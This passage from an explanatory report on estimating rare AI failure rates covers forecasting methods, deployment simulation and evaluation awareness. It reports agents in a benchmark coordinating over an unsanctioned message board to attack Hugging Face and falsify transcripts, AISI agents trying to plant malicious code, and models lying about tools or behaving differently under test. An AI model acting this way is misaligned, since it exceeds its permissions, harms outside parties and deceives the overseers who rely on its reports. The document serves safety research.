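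Even a reliable estimate at 10⁻⁴ would help in the earlier example of one catastrophe per century, where testing the model took 30,000 staged opportunities. If the model sometimes fails and a proposal can find those failures, a tenfold to twentyfold saving would cut that number to roughly 1,500 to 3,000.

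## Predicting failures in deployment from tests

A developer can test a new model on thousands of queries, or perhaps millions, but users may send it billions. The developer could know the failure probability of every tested query and still not know what the model will do with the others. Researchers at Anthropic have tried to predict this by extrapolating from the riskiest queries in a small test. A team at OpenAI instead replays old conversations with the new model before its release and counts the failures.

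### Giving every query a risk score

If a model passes every query in a test, the results contain no trend to extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the behavior being tested for. This probability can differ a millionfold between two queries that both pass an ordinary test.

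A test of 1,000 queries shows roughly how risky the worst query in 100 is, and the worst in 1,000. To learn about the worst in a million, a developer has to extrapolate. Raw probabilities are awkward for this because they can't exceed 1 and may span forty orders of magnitude, so Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score (with natural logarithms):

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ becomes a score of −4.5, 50% becomes 0.37, and 99% becomes 4.6. The score has no upper or lower limit, and a higher score means a riskier query.

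### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Its central theorem concerns the maximum of many independent draws from one distribution. If the maximum, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable distribution as the sample grows, that distribution must have one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores lead to the Gumbel shape, for which the chance that the maximum exceeds x is

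1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β))

where μ sets the location and β the spread. For large x this is very nearly e^(−(x − μ)/β), and the logarithm of that is a straight line in x. The upper tail of the individual scores then follows a straight line too. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ,

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

with a negative slope a. The theorem doesn't explain why the shape should be Gumbel. Jones and colleagues offer a loose analogy with the way a model's average error falls as training grows, so the case for the line rests mostly on how well it fits.

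The forecast takes four steps:

1. Score every query in the test and keep the ten highest scores.
2. Fit a straight line to them by least squares, treating the i-th highest of m scores as the one that a share of about i/m of all queries exceeds.
3. Set S to 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment, and solve for the score: ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.
4. Convert the score back into a probability: p = exp(−e^(−ψ)).

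As an invented example, suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives a line with a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. For a million queries, ln n is 13.8, so the forecast score is (13.8 − 19.5)/5.68, or −1.00, and the probability is about 7%. The same calculation for other volumes gives:

| Riskiest query in | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.62 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
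| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 7% |

The ten highest test scores cover only the top two rows, and the rows below are extrapolated. A tester who sampled one answer per query would almost certainly have seen no failures. But if the extrapolation holds, a million user queries should produce about 1.3 harmful answers, mostly from queries that each produce a harmful answer less than 2% of the time.

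### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, and had a version of Claude without refusal training write 100,000 queries designed to draw out the answer to each. In most experiments the "failure" was one fixed sentence containing the key fact, because the probability of a given sentence takes a single pass through the model to compute. They divided the queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The average errors, in orders of magnitude, were:

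| What they forecast | Line through the highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. A minority of very large misses raises that average, since 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were that close. An underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model, and the method underestimated the riskiest query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

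A fixed sentence is a poor proxy for harmful help because the same instructions can be worded in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 answers per query and counting the answers that contained a keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, probably in part because sampling can't detect probabilities much below 1 in 500, which leaves less room for large errors.

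They also studied whether a model's instructions could make it choose a misaligned action. They generated 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying its own weights elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average, while forecasts based on a bell curve were off by 0.12. The errors were 0.14 and 0.18, respectively, when no instructions in the test had made the misaligned choice more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

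The longest extrapolation, from 100 queries to 90,000, covers almost three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries but say checking this would be too expensive.

### When the line bends

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares its method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The comparison also illustrates the method's risks, because in many lakes the temperature drops suddenly at a certain depth.

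In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested forecasts of failures in deployment made from a smaller test set. They used prompts marked as toxic by the makers of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For each prompt, they computed the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven open models they tested. In one case, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60. They chose that case to illustrate a large error, but the deployment set was only about eight times the size of the test set.

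Schwarzer and Niekum trace the forecast error to three sources. The first is chance, because ten scores are a small sample. With the usual way of fitting the line, this tends to make forecasts too high, which may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. The second is curvature. If scores rise faster than a straight line as queries get rarer, the forecast is too low, and if they level off, it is too high. The third is a rare kind of query that is missing from the test. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a model must keep a password secret and 0.32% of the prompts are specially optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually contains none of these attacks, so the line describes only the ordinary prompts, but a deployment of 891 prompts usually contains at least one.

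More careful curve-fitting can't solve that last problem, because scores on common queries may contain no information about rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its highest scores fall on the line. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold. But the training needs examples of the rare kind of query, and they tested it only on kinds included in the training, so it gives no protection against a kind that nobody has thought of.

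### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Jones and colleagues had a model write their queries. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, use what people really asked. Their method, developed at OpenAI, works like this:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
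2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have a judge (another model with fixed instructions) count each known kind. Its rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations and compare.

Reliability engineers would call the old conversations a sample from the operational profile. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million of them, from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026 (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4). They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of harmful content or interaction, such as hate, and the other nine were mostly kinds of deception, such as lying about a tool's results.

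For GPT-5.4 they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They improved the simulation after the release and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real outcomes. The forecasts were therefore blind to the results but did not all precede the release. Some of them, per 100,000 replies, were:

| Behaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
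|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

(In "calculator hacking", the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had looked something up.)

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that its median forecast of a behaviour's rate was off by a factor of 1.5 across the releases. That is impressive for behaviours that occur a few times in 100,000 replies, but the rates often change little between models. For the full list of behaviours in GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as in GPT-5.2 also gives a median error of a factor of about 1.5. Williams and colleagues predicted that their method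 would beat this assumption, but their statistical test did not support the claim.

The simulation did better when behaviour changed, coming closer than the no-change assumption in eight of the eleven categories whose rates moved by a factor of 1.5 or more. Across three releases, it got the direction of such changes right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's existing tests on difficult prompts. But a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change, and a large error can outweigh the benefit. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, while the no-change assumption would have been only about three times too low. The forecast was also too low for eight of the eleven kinds of harmful content or interaction.

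### Simulating tools

Williams and colleagues separated two causes of forecast error by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Since the model and the conversations then match real use, any remaining error comes from the simulated environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors, and without its effect the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and they have since fixed that software.

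Tools are harder to imitate because a coding agent may make hundreds of calls that read and change files, and each result depends on the state of the outside world at that moment. Developers can't run an unreleased model on live systems to find out whether it damages them, so the team had another language model simulate the tool results. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a store of past tool results and read-only network services.

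To test how realistic the simulations were, a judge tried to pick out the real session from a pair. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked the extra resources and 49.5% of the time when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to those in the real sessions.

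These checks are weakest for unusual actions, the cases a safety engineer would care about most. The simulator can copy the recorded results when the new model does roughly what the old one did, but if the new model deletes a directory that no previous agent has touched, the simulator has to predict the result without a record to copy.

### Matching the tests to real use

Both methods assume that future queries will resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues guaranteed this by splitting a single batch of generated queries at random. They leave open what happens when users or attackers change their behaviour.

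Williams and colleagues come closer to real use, but their sample covers only part of it. They left out business accounts, software that calls the model directly, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. They also excluded coding agents, except in the Codex experiment. These exclusions remove much of the use in which a model can take consequential actions.

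The way people use a model also changes over time. For the median category, rates varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during those weeks. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling from the most recent conversations. But these are still conversations with the old model, and people will try new things with a more capable one. If the new model has a tool that the old one lacked, no earlier conversation shows how people use it.

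The changes in use between these releases added only modest errors, but that result comes from categories that occur at least a few times in 100,000 replies. Rare failures are much more sensitive to a mismatch between tests and deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions of risk scores can be arbitrarily similar by two standard measures and still have very different extremes in a large enough deployment. A test set could therefore match everyday use closely and still give a badly wrong estimate of the risk from the worst query in a billion.

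Outsiders also can't see private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried using 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. That is good enough for a rough independent check on common misbehaviour in chat, though nobody has shown that it works for agents.

### Judges and behaviours without a name

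Williams and colleagues use the same judge before and after release, which makes the comparison fair but hides the judge's mistakes. If the judge misses half the lies in both sets of conversations, the forecast can still look perfect, because the method predicts the judge's count, not the true number. For the deceptive behaviours, the judge also reads the model's written reasoning. A "fabricated fact", for example, is one that the model presents as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't. If future models reason less openly, the measured rate could fall while the true rate stays the same.

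A developer who uses the method of Jones and colleagues has to define the behaviour first, because otherwise there is no probability to measure. But an auditor can read replayed conversations without knowing what to look for. Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour.

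An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. If the audit's assumptions hold, this rules out any new kind that occurs more often than about once in 35,000 replies. One assumption is that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. That is hard to verify, especially for deception the auditor has never seen before.

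### How far the two methods reach

OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, or 5 × 10⁻⁶. The earlier example of one catastrophe per century required a failure rate of 10⁻¹¹ per action. If a message counts as one action, that rate is about 500,000 times lower than the simulation can measure. The lowest measurable rate falls only in proportion to the number of conversations replayed, so replaying more can't realistically close the gap.

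Extrapolation covers more actions than direct testing does with the same number of queries. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts against at most 100,000 distinct queries, six orders of magnitude short of the century's 10¹¹ actions. A developer who scored 100,000 queries and extrapolated along a straight line for another three orders of magnitude would reach 10⁸ actions, still three orders short. A test of 10⁸ queries would close the gap if the line held. Scoring that many is conceivable when the failure is a fixed sentence, but takes much more compute when each query needs hundreds of sampled answers. Estimates for single queries, like those of Angell and colleagues, could reduce the compute needed, but the forecast would still depend on a straight line that nobody has checked that far.

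Scoring replayed conversations instead of invented queries would combine the two methods and give the extrapolation a more realistic starting point. Replays could also measure the first of the three factors in the century example, the chance that an action offers an opportunity for catastrophe. That chance was 10⁻⁴, twenty times OpenAI's floor. Measuring how often the model then fails would still require staged opportunities, because a million replayed actions would contain only about a hundred real ones.

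## Failures that attackers or the system itself bring about

Replays and extrapolations both treat the next input as a random draw from some distribution, but attackers choose their inputs. Copies of one model can also all fail on the same day for the same reason, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. The formulas for failure rates still produce a number in these situations, but it can be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

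### Attackers who keep trying

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain request once in 10,000 attempts. An ordinary user asks once and almost certainly gets a refusal, but an attacker can ask again. If the tries are independent, the earlier formula for repeated use gives:

| Tries | Chance of at least one harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
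| 46,000 | 99% |

A service could block each user after 100 tries, which would leave a single attacker with a 1% chance of success. A hundred attackers together would bring the chance that at least one succeeds back to 63%.

Independence is a fair assumption when the model answers the same request afresh each time, but less so when the 10⁻⁴ is an average over many different requests. A model that fails once in 10,000 tries on every request has the same average failure rate as one that always fails on one request in 10,000 and never on the rest. Repeating a single request against the second model almost never helps an attacker, but an attacker who already knows the bad request succeeds on the first try.

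Attackers also learn from their failures. In an invented example, an attacker's chance of success starts at 10⁻⁴ and grows by 10% with each try. The attacker then has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once within about 72 tries, instead of the 10,000 it would take without learning. Lowering the starting chance a hundredfold, to 10⁻⁶, delays this only to about 120 tries. How fast the attacker learns matters much more here than the failure rate the tester measured.

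Eliezer Yudkowsky's fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) gives an extreme case. A program reads one kilobyte at a time, so it has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, and 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. Its failure rate on random inputs is about 10⁻²³⁰⁰, compared with the 10⁻¹¹ required in the earlier example of one catastrophe per century. At a billion random inputs a second, the program would not fail before the end of the universe. Somebody who understands how it works might still find a bad input, and the failure rate doesn't indicate how long that would take.

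Severity ratings have a similar weakness. *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes security experts' habit of worrying about faults that do no direct harm, since a clever attacker can sometimes combine several of them into a serious one. A tester who counts only severe failures would miss these faults.

### Copies that fail together

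In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents at once. Each agent had to work alone and break into a target program through one specified weakness. The ExploitGym paper estimates that breaking in this way is impossible for 30% to 40% of the targets.

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that some agents, mostly ones with impossible tasks, found a way to leave messages for one another. Roughly 1,200 agents used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently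 mainly to find out how the benchmark would score them.

The failure rate depends on which agents go in the denominator. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents (the report gives only "tens of thousands"), the 700 that joined the attack were 3.5% of the total. They were 58% of the agents that used the board. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing joined it.

If agents failed independently at the lowest of these rates, the chance that ten randomly chosen agents would all join would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is absurdly low. For ten agents active on the board, each with a 90% chance of joining, it is 35%. Anyone who plans to have copies of a model check one another needs the 35% figure.

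About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. They had similar tasks and read the same messages. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but the investigators describe only one that refused outright. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but otherwise continued the attack. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found that only three to six agents considered telling a human, and none did.

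Redundant parts can fail together, as when a flood stops every pump in a building. The agents not only failed together but also helped one another. They shared passwords and divided up the work, and some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would give the others information. Wijk and colleagues think the group did things that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have done alone. The failures were therefore more numerous and more severe than independent failures would have been.

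Statistically, the 700 agents are closer to one failure than to 700. But the incident was not entirely isolated. Agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the software they had been using to communicate, which erased their messages. It restarted the experiments on 7 July, and agents were leaving each other messages again within a day.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards. The company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) adds that the safeguards in OpenAI's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues did not check these claims. The rates above therefore apply to these tests and may be much higher than those in OpenAI's products.

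The judge in this investigation was not independent of the system either. Wijk and colleagues had too much text to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. They found these agents often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The researchers noticed no lies but aren't confident they would have.

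### Counting unsanctioned actions in 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident the same month and reported it in August. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents based on seven different models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet, and AISI counted 19 such actions. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's human maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

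The report gives the totals by model, and subtraction fills in the rest:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. If the runs were independent, the 95% ranges would be about 10% to 36% for Mythos 5 and 0.1% to 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no unsanctioned action in 44 runs combined, which would still be consistent with an average rate of up to about 7%.

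The runs were not independent, though. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent. The true ranges are therefore wider than these, but estimating how much wider would require knowing which runs influenced which.

The conditions were unusual too. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. The instructions can't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents took unsanctioned action even when they had everything they needed. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

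### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell when it is in a test. It can bias a measured failure rate, and a simple formula shows how. Let r be the share of tests that the model recognises, g its failure rate when it does not recognise the test, and h its failure rate when it does. Then

measured failure rate = (1 − r) × g + r × h

Suppose a model fails 1% of the time when it classifies a situation as real and never when it detects a test (g = 0.01, h = 0). If it detects 90% of the tests, testers will measure a failure rate of about 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate, and running more tests will only narrow the uncertainty around that wrong figure.

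A clean run also proves less. Only the share 1 − r of the tests gives any information about real use, so the rule of three becomes

g ≤ 3/((1 − r) × n)

With 10,000 clean tests and r = 0.9, the bound is 3 in 1,000 instead of 3 in 10,000. If the model recognises every test, there is no bound.

A tester who knew r could correct for it. Counting signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning gives only a lower limit, because a model might recognise a test without writing so. Recognition is probably most common in staged emergencies, which are the tests that catastrophic risks require, because real emergencies are rare and staged ones can look contrived. Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI does, should make tests harder to recognise, but it can't easily supply emergencies.

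Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI does not know when its agents understood that their actions were real, or how far they believed that they were in a fictional scenario. Its evidence so far is mixed. If an agent took the people it was deceiving to be part of the exercise, the 21% for Mythos 5 overstates how often the model would knowingly deceive real people. (This would be little comfort to the people concerned.)

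In the Hugging Face investigation, the agents knew that they were doing a benchmark and wrongly believed that its scorer would read their transcripts. At least 20% of the agents studied showed a clear interest in tampering with those transcripts, and about 7% falsified small parts of them. Wijk and colleagues found only obvious, small-scale tests of falsification, though they might have missed subtler ones. Reasoning about how to hide from humans was rare and weak.

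These percentages show that a tester can't assume an agent's record of its own actions is accurate, though they don't measure r. Being in a test did not make either group of agents behave well, and the Hugging Face agents broke the rules to get a passing score.

### Why some researchers reject failure rates

Some researchers think a failure rate is the wrong measure for the worst AI risks. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with dividing AI alignment into two problems, judging whether a system's actions are good and avoiding catastrophes. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) call a setting "low-stakes" if no single action can be catastrophic, so good average performance is enough. In a "high-stakes" setting, developers have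 to avoid the worst-case failures.

Christiano argues that good average performance on the training data cannot make a powerful system safe, because one failure might quickly do irreversible damage. He says developers need to ensure that even systems that fail in new conditions, or with small probability, "will never fail too badly". He distinguishes benign failures, in which the system meets a situation it can't handle and performs poorly, from malign failures, in which it remains competent but works towards a goal nobody intended. He thinks eliminating every benign failure is neither necessary nor possible, but that developers have to rule out malign failures even in the worst case.

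The averaging goes wrong because malign failures all push towards the same unintended goal, so their harm adds up, whereas the harm from clumsy mistakes is scattered and some mistakes partly undo others. Christiano also looks for methods that would prevent strategic deception regardless of what neural networks turn out to learn. A low failure rate measured in today's models would not meet that standard.

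Yudkowsky draws his argument from computer security. He writes of attacks on software, "What matters isn't so much the “adversary” part as the optimization part". Any process that searches hard for a particular outcome can lead a system into states its designers never imagined. He thinks this applies to an advanced AI system that pursues its own goals, even without a human attacker.

Yudkowsky calls imagining attacks and blocking each one "ordinary paranoia". Someone with the "security mindset" instead asks which assumptions the system's safety depends on, and tries to remove them. For example, a programmer might hide a file of passwords and then hide the key that decrypts it. Yudkowsky points out that seven hidden keys are barely safer than two, because whatever exposes the first two will probably expose the others. It is better to store only a scrambled version of each password, which can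 be used to verify the password but can't be turned back into it.

He concludes that AI developers should never run "a search that will hurt you if the search comes up non-empty". If a system would do harm as soon as it found a way, its clean record shows only that it hasn't found one yet. Its failure rate could jump when its abilities improve, and earlier tests would not have measured the new rate.

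### How far the replies succeed

One reply is that a failure rate is still meaningful if its conditions are stated. A tester can't predict how often attackers will appear, but can measure how often a given team succeeds in 40 hours of trying. The chance that an agent joins an attack after finding other agents planning one is also a valid probability, and in July it was above 90%.

Some theorists take the same approach to misalignment. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves guarantees that agents will accept correction and shutdown, and bounds the probability that they won't when their learning and planning are imperfect. The proofs apply to agents that rank five separate goals in a strict order, which is not how developers build today's language models.

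The evidence supports this reply for conditions that testers can identify and reproduce. OpenAI could have measured how often its agents misused their shared software, because the misuse was already happening. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's finding that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the breach, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. The reply is much weaker for the situation that worries Yudkowsky most, in which a system has a real chance of escaping human control. Nobody can stage that safely, and a convincing imitation may be impossible.

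Another reply is that security engineers already protect systems against opponents who don't act at random, sometimes by using probabilities. A modern encryption key might have 2¹²⁸ possible values, and at a billion guesses a second, finding it takes about 5 × 10²¹ years on average. This calculation holds for any attacker who can only guess, because the defender chose the key at random. A trained neural network has no equivalent of the random key, so there is no similar calculation for how long it will resist an attacker.

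Engineers can still restrict what a system can do, and the incidents support this part of the reply. In the AISI case, monitoring detected unusual data transfers, staff shut down the runs within about an hour, and a cautious maintainer rejected the malicious code. AISI adds that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. Yudkowsky would accept much of this. He recommends, for instance, that a system wait for an operator's approval before using any new ability. But the follow-up dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, distinguishes a simple internet-connected system, whose builders can look up established defences, from a very new kind of system, whose builders have to invent their own. An agent is the second kind of system, even though limits on its permissions can mostly rely on established defences.

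The reply backed by the most data is that the failures seen so far have happened at measurable rates. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in about a fifth of its runs, a rate that testers can detect with a few dozen runs. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that others rely on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Developers can use measurements like these to see whether a new model is better or worse than earlier ones.

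Christiano himself gives some reason to expect early signs. He argues that a network becomes competent only through training, so a malign failure has to use abilities that the network already used during training. He thinks this gives researchers who can look inside the network something to find. He calls the point subtle, and it doesn't imply that ordinary tests will reveal the failures themselves.

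But testers were bound to notice failures that happen in one run out of five. Their frequency is no evidence that other kinds of failure are equally easy to find, though it does count against the idea that misaligned behaviour always stays hidden until it is too late. The incidents also support part of Christiano's case, because the agents worked together skilfully towards a goal that OpenAI had not set, and OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The incidents don't show that the agents had lasting aims of their own beyond getting a good score.

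One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". A later model that broke rules only where nobody was likely to notice would have a lower measured failure rate than the July agents, and testers could easily mistake the lower rate for progress.

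## Whether training reduces rare failures

Developers might be able to lower a very low failure rate even if they can't measure it. They can hope that a better model fails less often in every way, including rare ones, or they can train against failures directly. Some evidence supports each approach, but almost all of it concerns failure rates far above those that matter for catastrophes.

### When ordinary accuracy carries over

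The case for optimism starts with image classifiers. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared models' accuracy on ordinary test data with their accuracy after a distribution shift. The two were strongly correlated on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, on satellite images and on wildlife photographs, and the correlation held across network designs, training-set sizes and lengths of training. If it held everywhere, developers could improve accuracy under distribution shift just by raising ordinary accuracy.

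The correlation between accuracy on the original distribution and accuracy on shifted data was weaker for some of the synthetic corruptions in CIFAR-10-C and for Camelyon17, which tests tumour detection on slides from a new hospital. Both accuracies are averages, so rare failures barely affect them.

### Agents that became more accurate

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, asked whether two years of progress had made AI agents more reliable as well as more accurate. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing and file handling. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and they used only the 26 tasks whose answer keys had passed a check.

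Each agent tried every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, made tools fail a fifth of the time, changed data formats, and asked the agents how confident they were. From this they calculated twelve measures in four groups:

- consistency (does the agent do the same thing each time?);
- robustness (does it cope with faults and rewording?);
- predictability (does its confidence match its results?);
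- safety (how often does it break rules, and how badly?).

If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds on four out of five attempts scores 0.36, while an agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds.

The overall reliability score averages the first three groups. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out so that an average would not hide rare, serious violations. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the results, and these five agents show the pattern:

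| Accuracy | Reliability score | Outcome consistency | Tasks with a rule violation | Average severity of violations (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1% | 0.12 |
| 79.1% | 0.84 | 0.81 | 3% | 0.50 |
| 79.0% | 0.86 | 0.87 | 6% | 0.53 |
| 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 9% | 0.52 |
| 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 33% | 0.60 |

Across all 15 agents, accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, while the reliability score ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability lags behind capability. The two still rise together, with a correlation of about 0.92 by a rough calculation from the tracker's table. Each additional ten percentage points of accuracy is associated with an increase of about 0.026 in the reliability score.

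The violations are closer to what a safety engineer would ask about, and they give the hopeful case some support. Between the least and the most accurate agent, the share of failed tasks fell about fourfold and the share of tasks with a violation fell about thirtyfold. But the three agents with nearly the same accuracy broke rules in 1%, 3% and 6% of tasks. Multiplying frequency by severity, as Rabanser and colleagues do, makes the third agent's risk about 25 times the first's. (The 1% is a rounded figure based on few cases, and another language model judged the violations, so the ratio is very approximate.)

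The most accurate agent was also poor at recognising its own mistakes. Given one task it had solved and one it had failed, it was more confident about the solved one only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its stated confidence would therefore give an operator little help in deciding which answers a person should check.

Some of the early pessimism came from an error in the first version of the study, where a formula gave zero consistency to any task on which an agent's five results were not identical. The team corrected the formula and also stopped agents from finding GAIA's answers in a file or on websites. The overall trend remained, and on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

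In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss how they might be wrong. A straight line through the reliability scores would reach 100% in about three years, but they don't expect the trend to stay linear, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also accept that reliability would stop mattering at high enough accuracy, which they put at 99.9% to 99.999% for unsupervised high-stakes work. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level.

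Neither side of this argument has data on rare failures. With five runs per task, even the violation rates go no lower than about one task in 100.

### The same model at 50% and at 80%

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, defined as the time a skilled person would need. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post (tdo, 2025), quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% cut the horizon by a factor of about 5.5.

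METR fits a smooth curve to the results. Written in terms of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), it is

odds of success = (H/t)ᵏ

where H is the 50% horizon, t is the length of the task and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two horizons give k ≈ 0.8. If the curve held further out, the model's 99% horizon would be about 29 seconds.

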